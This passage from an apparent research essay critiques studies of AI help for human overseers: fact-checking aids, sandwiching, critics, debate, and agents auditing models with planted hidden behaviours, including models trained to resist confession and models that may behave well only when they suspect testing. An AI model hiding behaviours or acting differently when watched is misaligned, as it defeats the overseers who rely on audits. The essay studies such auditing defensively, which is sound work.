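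They then tested whether the AI could help people with those difficult sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, saw either no help or one of nine selections from the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy for three of the groups:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
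| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. The fullest version in the table raised people's average accuracy by 2.5 points, which was not significant, and lowered it by about 16 points where the AI was wrong. People shown only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

An overseer would want this pattern, and it makes sense, because search results can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. But the support for it is weaker than it looks. Showing people the evidence was the only one of nine kinds of help with a significant average gain, and its p-value of 0.023 is well above the 0.006 that a standard correction for nine comparisons would require. When the researchers offered people a bonus for accuracy, the gain shrank to 3.5 points and was not significant.

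### When participants come back

Jain and colleagues describe their experiments as between-subjects, and nobody worked in more than one of the ten groups. But people could return for further sessions, and the researchers later opened new experiments to all previous participants. In the last wave, the same person could work in several conditions.

In the study's main result, the combination of people and AI reached 91.3% when the people judging the difficult sentences had the evidence, compared with 89.3% when they had no help. But the 89.3% comes from the first wave and the 91.3% from a later one, whose participants could have had much more practice. In the last wave, unassisted people scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%, and the combination reached 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they had the evidence. Practice could therefore explain most of the two-point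 gain, and Jain and colleagues mention it as a possible factor. Also in the last wave, people who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than people without help.

Returning participants are still valuable if the researchers link each person's sessions. The researchers can then see whether someone relies on the AI more or less over time, which is habituation as Wang and Baiocchi define it. They can also compare how people from the ten groups later do without help. If those who once had the evidence now do better than those who never did, they learned something from it. That comparison is fair only if the groups were alike to begin with and people from each were equally likely to return. Researchers still can't count each session as a new person, or compare two waves as if only the tool had changed.

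### Assistants and critics before 2025

Much of the optimism about AI help for overseers comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). They used an approach called sandwiching, in which researchers pick a task where an AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, let ordinary people work with the AI, and use the experts' answers only for marking. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects in one task, and in the other had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words.

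| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |

People with the AI beat both baselines, but their lead over the AI alone depends on how the researchers question it. The best method, which picked the most promising of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning, cut the lead on the exam questions from 18 points to about 10. An AI-alone baseline should use the best method that is practical to run, for the same reason that a tool should be compared with a strong alternative.

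The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped a fifth participant from each task because that person did better alone than the AI did, and they note that this makes it harder to see cases where the AI fails to help. Everyone worked with the AI first and saw the correct answer after every question, so any learning would have made the AI look less useful. The two conditions also used different samples of questions, which the researchers did not swap between conditions.

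*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they had sent the AI more than one message. This may be because people sent more messages on harder questions. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy, where people answer the questions they know and accept the AI's answers to the rest. People can beat both baselines this way without catching any of the AI's mistakes, though the advantage disappears once the AI can correctly answer every question they can.

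AI critics have the narrower job of pointing out errors. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to critique answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the idea at OpenAI to larger models and real requests for code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. Some wrote their own critique, while others started with an AI critique that they could edit, cut or add to. Contractors then rated the critiques without knowing their source.

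People working with the AI wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than the AI's own, but they included fewer imaginary bugs. A study that counted only the real bugs found would have shown no benefit from adding people to the AI.

The choice of bugs affected both baselines. Contractors planted some of the bugs and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, which made these bugs harder for AI. A human rater had already caught the natural bugs, which made them easier for people. The AI still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

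McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened in 6% of cases. The gap combines the effect of selecting suspicious answers with the effect of showing contractors a critique. To separate these effects, some contractors would have to review the same suspicious answers without seeing the critique.

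### Does debate help?

Debate rests on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Early experiments with human judges seem to conflict. Parrish et al. (2022) reported in two papers that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported that debate did help.

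Differences in design could explain much of this. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters in the two later studies could read a text that the judge could not see, so the debate gave the judge new information whichever side argued better. The later studies also compared debate with an adviser that was right only half the time, which is an easy baseline to beat. *Confirmation bias* adds that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became less accurate as this adviser became stronger, because they agreed with it more. But the studies also differ in debate length, and nobody can tell which difference matters until an experiment varies them one at a time.

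Later results fit the idea that information is important, but don't prove it. The debaters in Rahman and colleagues' study had reference sources, and accuracy rose by 7 points, but no group answered twice without help for comparison. Jain and colleagues showed one of their ten groups two AI analyses with opposite verdicts. This group could also search the web, and scored 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below people with no help. They may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other version.

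Carro and colleagues ran their trial with 507 people in five conditions. Each person judged one claim about a little-known scientific or technological development, before and after an AI debate or a conversation with one AI adviser. The debaters had no text that the participants couldn't see. Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with the adviser.

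A significant change in one group and none in another doesn't show that the groups differ. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to rise. The final scores differ by 9 points, and if the groups had about 92 and 80 people, as the percentages suggest, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points. The largest gain, from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy, came from combining the votes of several judges who had read the debate, with each vote weighted by confidence. Letting judges discuss the question after reading the debate added nothing.

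These trials still lack the most useful comparison, which is with an AI adviser that gives the answer it rates as best. Advisers work this way in practice, and their answers are usually right. In 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported no known published test in which human judges using another method had beaten a leading AI model advising this way. Carro and colleagues assigned their adviser a side, so their trial doesn't fill the gap.

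### Results that go out of date

Studies of AI advice become outdated quickly because the models giving the advice keep changing. When asked exam questions directly, the AI in Bowman and colleagues' study did no better than the average participant. Jain and colleagues built their fact-checker on Gemini 1.5 Pro and tested it on sentences from late 2023 and early 2024. A newer model would make fewer errors, but people might find the remaining ones harder to notice.

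As an AI improves, human review can go from raising accuracy to lowering it, even if the reviewers behave the same way. In the invented example, people follow right advice 95% of the time and correct wrong advice 20% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, so are they. If it is right 95% of the time, they would be right 95% × 95% + 5% × 20% = 91% of the time, about 4 points less than the AI alone.

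A study stays more useful if readers can redo this sum. They need to know how many cases the AI got right and wrong, how accurate people were on each kind with the AI's help, and how accurate they were on the same cases without it. The researchers should also publish the questions, the AI's exact version and instructions, and everything it wrote, so that others can run a newer AI on the same questions and see which of the old errors it still makes. Individual records are also worth sharing. Bowman and colleagues' conversations could be reanalyzed three years later only because they provided their data.

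The report should also say what participants were told about the AI's reliability and whether they had to give their own answer before seeing its advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which requiring people to answer first reduced over-reliance, so results from a study with this requirement may not hold for reviewers who see the AI's verdict immediately.

Recalculating for a better AI assumes that people would treat it like the old one, but they may well stop checking an AI that is almost never wrong. The laboratory could measure this by giving separate groups of reviewers advice that is wrong 5%, 20% or 40% of the time. Every group's cases would include the same few with the same wrong advice.

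## Automated stand-ins for human participants

Reviewers are the main constraint on every design so far. The laboratory has only 24, and it can't make them forget a flaw or a lesson from the tool. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task on its own and can operate other software, doesn't have these limits. The laboratory can start each search with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier searches, so there is no carryover and no need for a washout. One agent can search each of the eight models 16 times with the tool and 16 times without it, for a total of 256 searches, compared with 192 from all the reviewers together.

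Repeating the runs averages out luck in individual searches, but with only eight models, the standard error can't fall below the 5.3 points calculated earlier. Also, 16 runs of one agent are more like 16 attempts by one person who doesn't remember the earlier attempts than like single attempts by 16 people.

The main drawback of replacing human participants with agents is that the results describe how agents use the tool rather than how people do. An agent can read thousands of words of tool output without getting bored, whereas people in the study of student dropout often spent less than five seconds on an explanation.

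### Stand-ins before language-model agents

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the participant with a small machine-learning model. In their method, SimEvals, researchers first collect examples that pair the information a participant would see with the correct answer. They train the model on some of the examples and measure its accuracy on others. Repeating this for each kind of explanation shows which one contains the most useful information for the task.

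To compare the learner with people, the researchers recruited 80 crowd workers for each of two tasks, 20 for each version. In one task, a model set furniture prices from height and length, and workers said whether making an item longer would raise its price. In the other, they judged whether a model's training data gave some high earners a false age of 38, the fault from the earlier study of data scientists. Workers practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 without it. SHAP and GAM explanations, like those from LIME, score how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

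| Accuracy with | Furniture, learner | Furniture, people | Faulty data, learner | Faulty data, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The learner and the workers did best with the same explanations, but their gains differed in size. On the furniture task, LIME raised the learner's accuracy by 39 points and the workers' by 21. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to ignore small differences and to use the method to plan human studies, not to replace them.

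Their own pilot studies show why people are still necessary. Participants had two problems that the learner couldn't have revealed. They struggled when items had three or more measurements, and many misread a detailed definition of the importance scores as a strategy for answering.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested CLIP, an AI model that measures how well images and text match, on the questions from their trigger survey. They used it to compare each method's pictures with the eight answer options, then converted the similarities into confidence levels that added up to 100%. People did better and more consistently than CLIP, and the researchers concluded that human trials "seem to be the best standard".

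The comparison between people and CLIP is rough, because people were scored by the share who chose the right trigger, while CLIP was scored by its confidence in that trigger. If CLIP had given the right option 30% and each of the others 10% on every question, it would always have ranked the right one first but scored only 30%. CLIP is also far less capable than current models, so its failure is weak evidence about them.

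### An agent that searches for hidden behaviours

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, partly to avoid this problem. They used an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. They ran the agent 16 times per model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

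| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most successful one had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models. On models given the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than with chat alone.

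The second and third rows of the table use the same techniques, so the gap between them reflects how the agent worked. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the second AI. A reviewer who had just been trained on the tool would probably try it, so a human trial might find a benefit that this one missed.

Other agent failures could easily happen to people too. Agents that read the automated auditor's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of those runs they used their questions on ideas from the summaries. The benchmark also has no clean models, so its success rates don't reflect false alarms.

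### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on natural behaviours with CHIVE, an automated process that finds odd behaviour in ordinary models and investigates its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script and, in 26 of 30 responses, misstated the range of numbers a function could return. When the investigating agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the error, so the names had caused the mistake.

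Experiments like this supply questions with known answers. A second agent read the transcript, meaning the prompt and the model's response, and estimated the probability that a particular edit to the prompt would substantially change the behaviour. It did this with the transcript alone and with up to five calls to one of three tools that read activations. The score is the chance that the agent gives a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't, so 0.5 means guessing. The table shows the results for 1,294 questions about Gemma:

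| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and both autoencoders made Gemini significantly worse. Allowing more tool calls made no difference.

The tools did change the agents' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Signal detection theory separates the two changes:

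transcript only: d′ = z(73%) − z(26%) = 1.26

with the tool: d′ = z(63%) − z(19%) = 1.21

Opus told the edits apart about as well as before, but it answered "no effect" more often. The tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 edits that had an effect.

These results cast doubt on gains measured with planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues explain that narrow training on a flaw tends to leave traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to the conversation, so an agent can look for those traces. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually in the prompt, where anyone can read it. A tool could therefore do well on planted flaws by detecting traces of the training that planted them.

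CHIVE doesn't prove this, because it differs from AuditBench in both the task and the type of flaw. CHIVE's agents already knew the behaviour and had to predict the effect of an edit, while AuditBench's agent had to discover an unknown behaviour. Using CHIVE's prediction task with planted flaws would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the type of flaw.

One of the researchers, commenting on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, called it a fair test that had lowered their opinion of the tools. They did not consider it a test of the strongest case for interpretability, however. That case concerns questions that outputs can't easily settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. A comparison with the transcript alone would be useful even for those questions,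 but Karvonen and colleagues point out that most interpretability case studies in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, don't include one.

### Do agents and people agree?

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 AI models adapted versions of five published human studies of explanations. For most of the studies, they ranked the explanations by the models' results and correlated this ranking with the ranking from the human results. The average correlation across the five studies was 0.65. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven models and reproduced most of the conclusions of a single study.

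The study whose task was closest to finding flaws had 70 healthcare professionals improve a model's training data with one of three dashboards. The average correlation with the human ranking of the dashboards was 0.57, but two Claude models scored −0.50. A correlation of 0.5 means that one of the three pairs is in the wrong order. Three dashboards can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those correlate positively with the human ranking, so agreement on one such study is weak evidence.

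Kenny and colleagues also work out when agents will rank tools in the same order as human results would. Suppose agents score 25 points higher than people at finding flaws with tool A, and 35 points higher with tool B. Because these errors differ by 10 points, if A is better for people, the agents will rank it first only if its lead is more than 10 points. Stand-ins are therefore least reliable for close comparisons, which are also the hardest to settle without a trial.

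An automated stand-in can put results in the right order but still get their sizes wrong. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used a study in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best stand-in's reliance rates were off by an average of 22.5 points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subject areas, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6, and two samples of people would be expected to disagree by about 3.5. Wang and Hu tested older open models, so current ones may do better, but *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reran 12 human studies with AI agents, found that larger models didn't reliably improve agreement with the human results.

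Stand-ins also tend to find effects that people don't show. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a test on 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. However, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a positive result from it would say almost nothing about whether people would show the effect. (Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect.)

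None of these comparisons had people and agents search the same models for planted flaws. To test whether agents can stand in for people in studies of oversight tools, researchers should give both groups the same tools and the same models, some flawed and some clean. They should compare each tool's effect on the two groups as well as the groups' find rates, and judge how closely agents match people against how closely two groups of people match each other. The tools should include some that don't help people and some that the researchers didn't use when setting up the agents.

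### Combining agents with people

Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to correct the simulated results. Suppose agents show a tool effect of 30 points on 40 extra models. On the eight models that people also searched, the effect is 28 points for agents and 18 for people:

calibrated estimate = 30 + (18 − 28) = 20 points

This could ease the shortage of models, because agents can search far more of them than people can. The benefit depends on how closely the tool's effects on agents and people correlate across models. If both effects have a standard deviation of 15 points between models, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the models' contribution to the standard error from 5.3 points to 4.1. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.8, so this simple correction would make the estimate less precise. The laboratory would have to estimate the correlation from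 only eight models.

### Three uses for the laboratory

The case for stand-ins is strongest in screening, because people still test whatever passes. A laboratory with ten versions of a tool could use agents to choose two for its reviewers to test. Before dropping a version, the laboratory should check that the agents actually used it. Simulated participants can also help debug the instructions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes reading their reasoning to see whether they understood a question as intended.

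Agents could also help calibrate difficulty. In AuditBench, the agent that could only chat with the model identified the planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. The laboratory could use results like these to spot a possible ceiling or floor effect without using up any reviewers. A flaw that is easy for an agent to find may still be hard for a person, so a few people should try some from each end of the range.

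Replacing human participants with agents makes sense when agents will do the auditing anyway, since they are then the tool's real users. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews agents that already choose and run interpretability tools on their own. The laboratory should test the agent it plans to use, and test again when the underlying model changes, because a tool that makes no difference to Claude's performance may worsen Gemini's. If its agents keep notes from one audit to the next, carryover returns, and tests on fresh copies will give the wrong answer. If a person has to approve the agent's report, only a trial with people can show whether they notice when the report is wrong.
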